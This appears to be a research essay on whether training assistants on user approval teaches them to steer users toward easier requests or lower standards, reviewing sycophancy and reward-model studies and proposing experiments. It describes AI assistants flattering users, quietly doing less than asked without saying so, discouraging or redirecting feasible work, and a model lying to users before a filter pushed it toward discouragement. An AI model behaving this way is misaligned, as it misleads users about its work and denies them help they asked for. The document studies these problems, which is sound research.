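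*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment that randomised access to AI. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI help available to some of them, then alone again. Speed rose by 1.95 correct answers per minute for those with no access to AI, 1.66 for those with costly access and 1.32 for those with cheap access. The difference between no access and cheap access could easily be chance (p just under 0.10 on a one-sided test). The researchers' predictions of final speed, based on speed in the middle stage, were too high for people who had used AI, so success with an assistant was a misleading guide to skill.

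Neither experiment measured whether people became less critical of the assistant. Dependence could also make requests harder, because someone who gives up sooner has more reason to hand the difficult parts to the assistant.

### The appeal of agreement

People can prefer a chatbot that agrees with them even without weeks of exposure to it. Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a popular chatbot with its ordinary settings. Lee (2026) summarises the results in a Korean-language article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. People liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were more willing to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more thoughtful messages. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming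 one.

Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned rather than what they knew afterwards, and each person had only one conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar preference when 500 people tried an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Such preferences, like the paired choices OpenAI collected, can reward flattery even if users' standards don't change.

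The only standard the affirming chatbot changed in the three-week trial was the one people applied to each other. Those who used it rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, but were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked with an affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem.

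This can benefit an assistant even if its own appeal stays the same, because its human competitors have become harder to like. Akbulut and colleagues saw something similar after five days of relationship advice. In two of their three groups, people became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, but this didn't happen in the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of personal data seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend.

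*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 for ones in which Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. Severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs was the most common of the three, but it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In many of those, the user sought confirmation of a suspicion, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer.

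The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average in every subject area. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words, for example by sending a message it had drafted. These users often regretted what they had done. Users gave low ratings to bad guidance when they discovered the harm before the conversation ended, but someone who regrets a message a week later may never come back to rate it.

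Risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, even within personal subjects. Users may have come to trust Claude more or confide in it more readily. But Sharma and colleagues point out that the people giving feedback may have changed instead. As Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people have reason to press thumbs-down over broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. They couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

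The researchers also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts to invite replies that take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best. The replies it picked were about as likely as the average reply to take over the user's judgement. The reward model didn't show the clear tilt toward such replies found in users' own ratings, but it did little to correct it.

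## What can preference data show?

When people compare replies, they mostly prefer one that answers the request to one that refuses, deflects or changes the subject. This is evidence against steering, because training on such choices should make assistants attempt more of what users ask. But the studies behind this finding provide little evidence about hard tasks that an assistant would do badly, where it would gain the most from redirecting the user. Researchers could test those cases directly with public data and open reward models.

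### What raters favour

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, using 23 features labelled by GPT-4. The fitted model predicted the preferred reply in 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. But the researchers chose the features in advance, and none concerned refusals, substitute tasks or clarifying questions.

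Newer methods find the features automatically. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress people's choices into a short list of written principles. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe how two replies differ using about four of 32 features. A language model then put each feature into words, and a regression estimated how much it changed a reply's chance of winning after adjusting for length. They applied the method to seven datasets. These are some of the features closest to redirection:

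| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical suggestions instead of reframing the question | +36 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Ends with a generic question such as "Anything else?" | +8 |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question | −5 |
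| Reddit | Answers without redirecting, deferring or challenging the premise | +1 |

The two largest numbers are less relevant than they look. On LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' replies, the refusals were often correct because the requests were sexual or violent. In Community Alignment, the less popular replies tended to bring in ethics or social criticism. For example, someone who asked for an elegant outfit got advice on sustainable fashion, which is a different subject but not an easier one.

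The results on questions are small and mixed. On Reddit, where people wrote the replies, replies with follow-up questions did somewhat better than those without. The generic closing question is the only feature in the table that both raises the win rate and might influence the next request. But it is a weaker nudge than an offer to write a letter, because it doesn't propose a task.

The main gap is that Movva and colleagues removed requests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness could dominate people's choices there and their method would probably not detect its effect. This excludes many of the tasks where an assistant might give a polished substitute instead of a flawed attempt, including the missed-appointments question from the clinic example.

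Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested redirection more directly. They asked 480 people to rate eight replies each to sensitive requests, such as how to recover deleted messages from a phone. For every request, GPT-4o had written five versions of the reply. Estimated satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 was as follows:

| Type of reply | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 |
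| Vague answer that doesn't admit to holding anything back | 4.1 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 2.8 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 |

People disliked being openly redirected about as much as being refused with an explanation. They were much more forgiving of a reply that quietly did less than they had asked, and rated it as far more compliant. Training on such ratings would therefore reward an assistant more for doing a smaller task without comment than for telling the user about the change.

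Reward models don't necessarily score vague answers this leniently. Zheng and colleagues scored the same kinds of reply with five reward models and GPT-4o, and the vague answer often ranked last among the four that held something back. But all the requests raised safety concerns and participants were playing assigned roles, so people may react differently when a chatbot says their records are too messy to analyse.

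### Labelling the moves

A test for steering needs labels for the ways a reply can lead someone away from a task. Five moves cover most of the cases so far:

| Move | What the reply does | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting | Offers an easier task in place of the one requested | Proposes a reminder letter |
| Narrowing | Does only part of the task | Analyses one spreadsheet of eight |
| Discouraging | Argues against attempting the task | Warns that messy records rarely support conclusions |
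| Needless question | Asks for something that wouldn't improve the answer | Asks which program created the files |
| Closing | Ends the conversation with the task unfinished | Wishes the manager luck |

The labels should also record whether the assistant admits to doing less than the user asked, since Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a lot. Existing scales can blur such distinctions. For instance, the five-point refusal scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates a hedged answer with missing details the same as a refusal with a useful alternative. The labels should also separate replies that close a conversation from those that end with "Anything else?", because Meta's models trained on heart reactions said goodbye more often but asked fewer closing questions.

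Needless questions are the hardest to label, because a good question and a stalling one can look identical. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), annotators compared the final answer that each question led to with an immediate answer, and ties went to the immediate answer. By that rule, a question is needless if it doesn't lead to a better answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) adds that the user must be able to answer the question. Its small model matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking 41% fewer questions, so some questions are evidently unnecessary. Labellers still shouldn't assume that questions are needless, since *Let Me Clarify* (2026) notes that assistants rarely ask for clarification despite years of evidence that it helps.

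A language model could apply the labels without knowing which reply was preferred, and people could check a sample. Movva and colleagues used GPT-5-mini in this way to compare 10,000 pairs per dataset on features they had chosen.

### Estimating the preference

Written as a formula, the Bradley–Terry model from the first section is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

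Normally a neural network computes the score r. Here the researcher writes it out as a sum:

r(y) = w × redirects(y) + c₁ × correctness(y) + c₂ × length(y) + c₃ × tone(y).

redirects(y) is 1 if the reply makes the move and 0 otherwise. Fitting the model to people's choices gives an estimate of w. Each of the five moves should have its own w, because raters may like one and dislike another.

If w is 0.3, a redirecting reply beats an otherwise equal one with probability σ(0.3), or about 57%. If w is −0.3, it wins about 43% of the time. The effect is smaller when one reply is already clearly better. For example, a w of 0.3 would raise an 80% chance of winning to only about 84%.

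The controls are necessary because raters respond to many things besides substance. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists biases in reward models towards length, confident wording, agreement and particular writing styles, among others. If redirecting replies are shorter and warmer than attempts, a preference for warmth could look like a preference for redirection in a regression without controls.

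Controlling for correctness can also hide the problem. A reply that proposes a letter makes few claims, so it contains few mistakes, which may be why it wins. Suppose raters dislike redirection (w = −0.4) but take one point off r for a visible mistake, and half of all attempts at hard tasks contain one. The redirecting reply beats a mistaken attempt with probability σ(0.6), or 65%, and a clean attempt with probability σ(−0.4), or 40%. Overall, it wins 52% of the time even though w is negative. If 80% of attempts contained a mistake, it would win 60% of the time. The researcher should therefore fit the model both with and without the control for correctness, because w measures what raters think of redirection itself when the control is included and is closer to what training would reward when it is left out.

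A positive w can reflect good judgement, because some tasks can't be done and a reply that explains this deserves to win. An expert, or a stronger model given several tries, could judge which tasks were feasible with the information provided, and the researcher would then estimate w separately for feasible and infeasible tasks. A preference for redirection would be a problem on the feasible tasks, where it would reward giving up.

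Estimating w for a rare move takes a lot of data. If n pairs each have exactly one reply that makes the move, the standard error of w is roughly 2/√n. Suppose that in 5% of 10,000 pairs, only one of the two replies contains discouragement. Those 500 useful pairs give a standard error of about 0.09, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.3. At 1%, there are only 100 useful pairs, and the standard error of 0.2 would make the same effect hard to tell from chance.

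Even a modest preference can matter, because training may amplify it. The usual training objective, which penalizes KL divergence from a reference model, has a known solution. In it, a reward advantage of w multiplies the odds of a move by e^(w/β) among otherwise equal replies, where β is the weight on that penalty. With w = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the odds rise about twentyfold, so a model that redirected users on 2% of hard tasks would do so on 29% at that solution. With w = −0.3, the rate would fall to 0.1%, so a general preference for direct answers could strongly protect against redirection. Real training usually stops well short of this solution, but amplification does happen. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, earlier work found that RLHF greatly enlarged a slight preference for longer replies. *DCRM* (2025) reports that the differences between preferred and rejected replies in training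 data resembled the changes in models trained on them.

### Probing reward models with matched pairs

Preference data can show a preference only about something that differs between the replies being compared. If both replies in every pair attempt the task, the regression can't estimate whether people prefer being redirected, however many pairs there are. Researchers can avoid this by writing the replies themselves so that some pairs include one that redirects the user and one that attempts the task.

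For each of several hundred hard but feasible tasks, they could prepare five replies of similar length and tone:

- a correct and complete answer;
- an answer with a minor mistake;
- an answer with a serious mistake;
- a partial answer that states what is missing;
- a smooth redirection to something easier.

A reward model would then score all five responses. If the redirection scores higher than only the seriously mistaken answer, the ranking is sensible, since a wrong analysis could do the clinic more harm than no analysis. If it also scores higher than the answer with a minor mistake or the honest partial answer, training on this reward model would favour avoiding hard work.

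A test of redirection needs to compare it with several versions of a reply that attempts the user's request, because the result can depend heavily on which version is used. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* describes a similar test built on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a convincing sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, though the sycophantic reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. A test that compared redirection only with clumsy attempts could similarly overstate how strongly the reward model favors redirection.

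*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used constructed pairs of responses to test reward models for biases towards length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, and found that the models favoured these features more than people did. The same comparison could help show where a preference for redirection comes from. If people and the reward model both prefer redirection, the cause lies in human judgement. If only the reward model does, better training data might fix it. The paper reduced the biases it studied by adding artificial pairs that contradicted each one to the training data, which brought the models closer to human judgements without making them worse overall.

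However, removing one bias can strengthen another, as the title of *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests. A developer who penalised substitute tasks should run the whole probe again, in case discouragement now scores better. In the booking experiment, the model similarly turned to discouragement after a filter removed many of its lies.

Researchers can also examine the reward model's internal features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents a reward model whose features have readable descriptions. One feature responds to calculation, programming and mathematical reasoning, and is associated with replies that people prefer. If researchers found a feature that responded to offers of an easier task and raised the score, it would show how the reward model was producing the result of the matched pairs.

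### Raters are not users

Most preference data comes from people who don't need the task done. In the misconception experiment, the crowd-workers choosing between replies weren't the people who held the mistaken beliefs. A rater with no connection to the clinic manager loses nothing if the analysis is missing, and may find the letter more pleasant to read.

Written instructions can have the opposite effect. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human choices, tell annotators to penalise answers that leave out important information and generally to ignore length. An annotator who follows them should mark down the reminder letter, even though a real user might give it a thumbs-up.

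Raters also see both replies at once, so the attempted analysis shows them that something could be done with the spreadsheets. The manager sees only the offer of a letter. Paired comparisons could therefore underestimate how well redirection does in a product, and researchers should also show people single replies, as Zheng and colleagues did.

A rater's choice between a flawed attempt at a request and a smooth redirection away from it is especially unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when replies have both strengths and weaknesses, raters form a judgement on the spot from whatever stands out. Time pressure makes them rely on superficial features. The paper recommends asking raters to score specific qualities separately and letting them answer "unsure". For replies like these, raters could say separately whether the reply did what the person asked and whether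 they, as raters, liked it.

### Following people through conversation logs

Even a perfect estimate of w shows only what raters reward at one moment. Steering also requires the reply to change what the user does next, and for that a dataset must keep later messages and identify the person. Public datasets differ in both respects:

| Dataset | Ratings | Later turns | Same person over time |
|---|---|---|---|
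| HH-RLHF | Choices between two replies | No | Too little data |
| PRISM | Rankings of up to four replies per turn | Within a conversation | Too little data |
| Community Alignment | Choices among four replies | Within a conversation | Yes, through annotator IDs |
| WildChat | None | Full conversations | Roughly, through disguised internet addresses |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | None | Full conversations | Too little information |

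WildChat suits the second half of the test best. The regular users that Zhu and colleagues followed account for about 59,000 of its conversations. However, an internet address doesn't always correspond to one person, since a family can share one and a traveller can have several. WildChat also covers only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anthropic has user ratings, but each rating that Sharma and colleagues studied applied to a whole conversation, and they couldn't link conversations by the same person.

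With WildChat, a researcher would label each reply for the five moves and each request for difficulty, then fit

dₜ₊₁ = a × redirectₜ + b × dₜ + the person's usual difficulty + error,

where dₜ is the difficulty of a person's request at step t. A negative a means that redirection predicts an easier next request. A second regression would replace dₜ₊₁ with satisfaction with the next reply. Steering predicts easier requests and higher satisfaction. If satisfaction rises even among equally difficult next requests, the person's standards may have dropped too.

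Testing whether redirection leads users to make easier requests requires comparing what they ask after the assistant redirects a hard request with what they ask after it attempts one. Suppose half of a user's requests are hard, whatever the assistant does. The request after a hard one will be easier half the time, so average difficulty will fall by the same amount whether the assistant redirected the hard request or attempted it.

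WildChat has no ratings, so satisfaction must be inferred from the user's next message, as in Jin and colleagues' work. Besides complaints and corrections, 4.8% of messages in that work repeated the request, a fairly clear sign of failure. To identify users who gave up without saying so, the researcher should also check whether the original task comes up again in a later conversation.

Leaving has to count as an outcome, because omitting the people who leave can reverse the result. Suppose the assistant redirects 100 managers and attempts the task for another 100. Of the redirected managers, 60 return and 48 of those (80%) are satisfied with the next reply. Of the others, 90 return and 63 of those (70%) are satisfied. Redirection seems to raise satisfaction by ten points, but it leaves 15 fewer satisfied managers.

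A more serious weakness of logs is that assistants don't redirect people at random. A manager who is losing interest in the problem of missed appointments may write a vague request, get a suggestion to try something smaller, and then ask for easier things. The loss of interest could explain both the suggestion and the easier requests, and only randomly assigning replies would rule that out.

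## What user study would test the claim?

The most direct test would randomly assign people to assistants that differ only in how training used feedback, then have them use the assistants for their own tasks for several weeks. If training on long-run approval causes steering, people using the assistant trained that way should start asking for easier things or accepting worse answers. They should also rate it more highly without getting better help.

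Recent trials come close to this design. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of one model for four weeks, and 89% finished. But the researchers decided whether each person discussed personal matters or British policy. Akbulut and colleagues set a relationship topic each day, and Ibrahim and colleagues had people choose from 16 prompts. Participants therefore had little or no room to move from hard requests to easy ones. The researchers also chose how the chatbots differed in warmth, memory or agreeableness, rather than letting those differences arise from different training rewards.

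*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training by comparing a small Llama model with a copy trained on ratings of single replies, which 1,500 people had given in 2023. Two years later, 530 of those people talked with both models without knowing which was which. They rated the copy 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, and it was also more flattering. The experiment took 52 minutes on average, so it could not show whether the people changed.

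### Three assistants

Researchers would train three versions of one model, with the same prompts, the same amount of training and the same rewards for accuracy and safety:

| Version | How training uses people's reactions |
|---|---|
| No-feedback | It ignores them |
| Single-reply | Each rating counts only for the reply that received it |
| Long-horizon | Ratings and return visits also count for earlier replies |

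A separate group of users would supply the reactions over several rounds of training. The researchers would then freeze all three versions, because if an assistant kept learning during the trial, they couldn't tell a change in the user from a change in the assistant. Two runs of the same training can produce different assistants by chance, so the researchers should train each version several times and divide its users among the resulting assistants.

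Comparing the single-reply and no-feedback versions would show the effect of learning from approval. Comparing the long-horizon and single-reply versions would test the more specific claim by showing what credit for later approval adds. If both feedback-trained versions changed users equally, the longer horizon couldn't be the cause.

Participants should be people who already have work for an assistant. In *Long-term Measurements*, a review of ways to study AI use over time, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn that scheduled sessions cause people to drop out, and that people who know their conversations are being logged may behave differently. Paying participants to complete surveys, but never to use the assistant, could reduce the first problem. Those who found the assistant useless could then stop using it, as real customers would, without losing pay.

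*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research that recommends studies of at least four weeks, so that nonlinear changes have time to appear. A reasonable schedule would be one week with an assistant common to all participants, six with the assigned version and two with the common one again. The assistants should not carry memories across the switch, since stored notes could make an old habit look more persistent than it is.

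### What to measure

A model would label each new request as hard or easy without seeing the reply, the date or the assistant's version. Experts would check a sample of the labels by testing how often a reference assistant succeeds at such requests. Conversation logs omit the tasks that people don't bring to the assistant, so the researchers could ask participants on Mondays what they need to get done that week, and on Fridays which of those tasks they took to the assistant, did another way or dropped. The answers would identify, for example, a clinic manager who still wants an analysis but has stopped asking the assistant for it. These questions might remind people of neglected tasks, so only a random half of participants should get them.

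**Quality.** Experts would score each version's work on a few hundred fixed tasks without knowing which version produced it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* points out that scoring only the last reply gives no credit for a useful question asked earlier, so some tasks should involve whole conversations.

To measure participants' skill at writing requests, the researchers would give everyone the same messy dataset at the start of the study and a similar one at the end. Each time, participants would write their own request for an analysis. The researchers would then give all the requests to the same assistant and score the resulting analyses.

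To test whether their standards change, participants would rate the same stored replies before and after using their assigned version. The set should include excellent, vague and subtly wrong replies, written in the styles of all three versions. One person's ratings will be noisy. In PRISM-X, people both rated and ranked four models in the same sitting, and the model they rated highest was the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. Averages over hundreds of people would be much steadier.

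PRISM-X also offers a cheap way to test this last measure. The share of returning participants who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their 2023 description of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Researchers could ask them to rate some of the 2023 replies again. Lower ratings would suggest that their standards had risen even though their stated ideals had not changed. Without random assignment, though, researchers couldn't tell why, since these people had also seen much better models since 2023.

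### Telling the explanations apart

The table gives the differences to expect between a feedback-trained version and the no-feedback version if only one explanation is at work:

| Explanation | Hard requests | Expert scores on fixed tasks | Ratings of stored replies | After the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards easier requests | Fewer | Same or lower | Same | Requests stay easier for a while |
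| Steering towards lower standards | Same | Same or lower | Higher, especially for weak replies | Ratings stay generous for a while |
| Better help | Same or more | Higher | Same or lower | Difference fades |
| Dissatisfied users leaving | Fewer overall, but no change within each person | Same or lower | Higher average, but no change within each person | Difference disappears if leavers are counted |
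| Habituation | Same | Same | Change mainly for the familiar style | Fades as people get used to the common assistant |
| Learning to ask well | Same or more | Same | Same or lower | Better requests continue |

If people are learning to ask well, their results on the messy dataset should also improve, which none of the other explanations predicts. People probably learn in all three groups, so only a difference between groups would be evidence of an effect from the assistant's training.

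A fall in hard requests isn't enough to show steering. If satisfaction falls too, the assistant may simply have disappointed people.

More than one explanation may be true. The long-horizon version might ask better questions and also lead people away from spreadsheets, in which case its expert scores would rise while people made fewer hard requests. The researchers could then use the split between quality and composition effects to estimate how much of the rise in satisfaction came from the easier mix of requests.

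The researchers must analyze data from everyone they assigned, even people who stop using the assistant, and should keep paying those people to complete the surveys. They should also collect the ratings of stored replies before participants switch assistants, because someone who moves from a poor assistant to a better one may rate everything generously out of relief, which could look like lower standards.

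The two weeks after the switch would show whether any change in what people ask for lasts. A manager who had stopped asking for help with spreadsheets only because the assigned version handled them badly might soon try again with a better assistant. If the manager still didn't ask, habit would be the more likely reason. A change that faded within days could still count as steering, because training would have rewarded it while it lasted.

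### How many people it would take

Suppose that 50% of requests are hard in the no-feedback group, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% at the 5% significance level. If each request came from a different person, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.50 − 0.45)² ≈ 1,560 requests.

Requests from the same person tend to be alike, so they carry less information than requests from different people. If each person makes m requests and the correlation between them is ρ, the researchers need 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many requests. With 20 requests per person and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 4.8, so each group needs about 7,500 requests, or 375 people.

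All these inputs are assumptions. Changing one at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | People per group |
|---|---|
| None | 375 |
| 100 requests per person instead of 20 | 325 |
| A fall to 48% instead of 45% | 2,350 |
| Adjusting for the first week, if it has a 0.6 correlation with later behaviour | 240 |
| A stricter threshold to allow for three comparisons between groups | 500 |
| 16% of people drop out | 445 |

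A week of measurements before the trial helps a lot more than collecting more requests from each person, which barely helps. The drop-out figure is close to the 15.7% that Ibrahim and colleagues lost from their chatbot groups over three weeks. Recruiting replacements restores the sample size but doesn't correct for any difference between the people who left and those who stayed.

The size of the effect matters most. In the earlier example, the satisfaction rate is 0.5 for hard requests and 0.9 for easy ones, so a five-point fall in the share of hard requests raises average satisfaction by only 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. A company might be pleased with that gain, or even half of it. A trial with 375 people per group could easily miss the 2.5-point shift that would produce half the gain, so a null result would rule out only fairly large effects.

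### A cheaper test of cause

Researchers could first test the mechanism on simulated users by training two copies of a small model to maximise total ratings over several tasks. For one copy, the simulated user chooses the next task after reading each reply, while for the other, the next task is fixed before the model replies.

Take the clinic example again, and suppose the fixed next task earns 0.7 on average whatever the assistant does now:

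| First reply | Score now | Next score if the user reacts | Next score if the task is fixed | Total if the user reacts | Total if the task is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt the analysis | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Propose the letter | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Training favours the letter only when the reply can influence the next task. So if the copy trained on users who react to its replies redirects people more often on new tasks that are hard but feasible, the likely cause is that its replies could influence the next task during training.

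For a fair comparison, the researchers should fix the next task but not the next message, so that both copies can ask a question about the current task and use the answer. Otherwise only one copy could learn to ask useful questions. Both copies should also practise on the same mix of tasks. The researchers could record the tasks that reacting users choose in each round of training and shuffle them among the users with fixed tasks. As with context swapping, an assistant that makes the next task easier then doesn't get the benefit.

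In this comparison, the researchers should also reset the simulated user's standards before each task. In another pair of runs, they could keep the tasks fixed and let those standards carry over, to test whether training rewards the assistant for lowering them.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* contains the nearest precedent. The researchers trained one assistant on fixed, logged conversations and another with a simulated user who reacted to its replies. On a benchmark of real requests, the first met 61.0% of the requirements and the second met 61.5%, a negligible difference. But the rewards also differed, covering only the next reply for the first assistant and the whole conversation for the second. The judges that gave the rewards were given the user's original goal, which would discourage steering, and the researchers did not measure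 redirection. They have released their code and trained assistants, so others could start by checking how these assistants handle hard tasks.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Kirk, Liu and colleagues repeated their PRISM-X experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, based on that person's profile and stated preferences. As a group, the simulated participants judged the four models much as the real ones did. The models' estimated popularity with the two groups correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, depending on the method.

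The simulators were far worse at predicting individuals. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance, their agreement with the real person was 0.22 when they ranked that person's conversations and 0.11 when they held their own conversations. People's rankings agreed with their own ratings at 0.57. The simulators were also strongly biased towards whichever model appeared first. When they held the conversations, they chose the first model as best 45% of the time and the last model 7% of the time.

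Differences in how real and simulated users react matter more for steering. In real conversations, when the model was warmer and more personal, users tended to become warmer and more personal in their next message. Simulated users were warm from the start and did not respond in this way. A simulation could therefore miss the model's influence on real users' moods or attachments.

Other differences could exaggerate steering. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and less likely to push back. For example, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19% of messages, compared with 8% for people. The customer-service agent succeeded 64% of the time with people but up to 78% with simulators. A simulated clinic manager might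 accept the reminder letter when a real one would insist on the analysis.

Making simulators realistic is hard. Zhou and colleagues scored them on how similar they were to people. People scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. When they instructed one simulator to behave more like the real customers, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, although some of its habits became more human.

Training a simulator on real conversations may work better, at least for some tasks. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks. An assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real ChatGPT users beat the original assistant in 58% of comparisons. One trained with an ordinary role-playing model won 51%, no better than chance, even though its score with that model had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of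 100. But in the airline and retail tasks, simulators trained to imitate users scored lower than the best general models, partly because they were bad at following instructions about their role.

Skills learned from simulated users can carry over to people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant entirely on simulated users to ask about details missing from a request for an image. They then had 76 people try to reproduce photographs with its help. These people got closer to the photographs and answered fewer questions than they did with the untrained assistant. However, the photograph fixed each person's goal, so the assistant had no chance to steer them toward an easier one.

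Simulations can test whether a training method produces steering when users react in a given way, but they can't show how often real people react that way. Researchers could estimate that rate by showing 400 people a reply that redirects a request they care about and recording how many accept the redirection. The margin of error would be about five percentage points. Comparing the result with the simulators' rate would help calibrate them for a single reaction, but not for a month of interactions. Mitchell and colleagues note that most current simulators cover only a few sessions and produce increasingly unrealistic scenarios over longer periods.

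### Ethics and cost

The human trial would deliberately expose people to an assistant that might lower their ambitions. Telling them exactly what the researchers suspect could change their behaviour. The consent form could instead say that the assistants had different training and might give less useful help, and the researchers could explain the rest afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone, including those who left early, and offered to delete their data. In their 119-person pilot, the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional tone of conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial.

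A steering trial should exclude medical, legal and mental-health advice, and should stop early if one version does serious harm. At the end, the researchers could show participants which Monday tasks they had dropped and offer to help with them. Privacy would be especially hard to protect because people would bring real work. A clinic's spreadsheets may contain patients' names, so the researchers should label requests automatically and keep the labels instead of the files. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for consent repeatedly during long studies, since people may not foresee what they will reveal.

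Payments to participants would be affordable. Paying 445 people in each of three groups for three hours of surveys at $20 an hour, the rate Akbulut and colleagues paid, would cost about $80,000. Expert scoring would add tens of thousands more. The feedback for training would be harder to obtain, because people react to so few replies. Researchers could pay users to rate every reply, but those ratings might differ from the reactions companies normally collect.

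### Tests that companies already run

Companies already have the feedback and the users this experiment needs. They assign people at random to different versions of an assistant, and when a test ends, they usually move everyone to the same version, which is the last stage of the experiment. If they keep a record of who had which version, they could continue to compare the groups' requests and ratings for several weeks. Any lasting difference would be an effect of the version people had used before.

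Under the same assumptions as before, a company running such a test with 50,000 people per group could detect a change of less than half a percentage point in the share of hard requests. It could also keep a small random group on an older version for months to look for slower changes.

Most candidate versions of an assistant differ in many ways, so a lasting change in users wouldn't by itself show that training on feedback was the cause. The best tests vary only the weight given to user feedback in training, as Meta's trial of heart reactions did.

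Mitchell and colleagues note that private companies own most of the long-term data on how people use chatbots, and that outside researchers can't study it. A company could publish weekly figures for each group without releasing any conversations: the share of requests that were hard, how satisfied people were with hard requests and with the rest, and how many people left. It would also need to publish its definition of a hard request and keep it fixed, since hard tasks become easy as models improve.

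## Which changes in users are objectionable, and can training avoid rewarding them?

Good help changes people. A tutor may leave students dissatisfied with arguments they used to accept, and a therapist may help a client stop wanting revenge. The client may then be much easier to satisfy, so a change that raises ratings isn't always objectionable. No formula separates good changes from objectionable ones in every case. Training can remove some of the reward for changing users, but developers first have to decide which parts of a person to protect.

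Users' requests and ratings can't show whether a change in users is objectionable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences either by respecting their agency or by shaping what they want. Suppose two clinic managers stop asking their AI assistants why patients miss appointments. The first manager's assistant showed that most of the clinic's records have no dates, so no analysis could answer the question. The second manager's assistant gave a vague warning about messy data, although the analysis was feasible. Both managers now ask for letters instead and rate them highly. If they learned all the facts, only the second manager would go back to asking about missed appointments.

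That test identifies changes that depend on a false belief, without anyone having to decide what the managers ought to want. But it doesn't help when a person knows the facts and has come to care about different things.

### Alice and Derek

Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her health, may know exactly what her diet is doing to her and still be content with it. If we judge the assistant by her later view, it did well, but judging it by her earlier view would mean that it should keep refusing to order fast food, however carefully she has reconsidered.

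Carroll and colleagues take another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and rate every step of it at −10. Helping him achieve his ambition would make him miserable, but deferring to how he would later feel would mean disregarding what he now cares about most.

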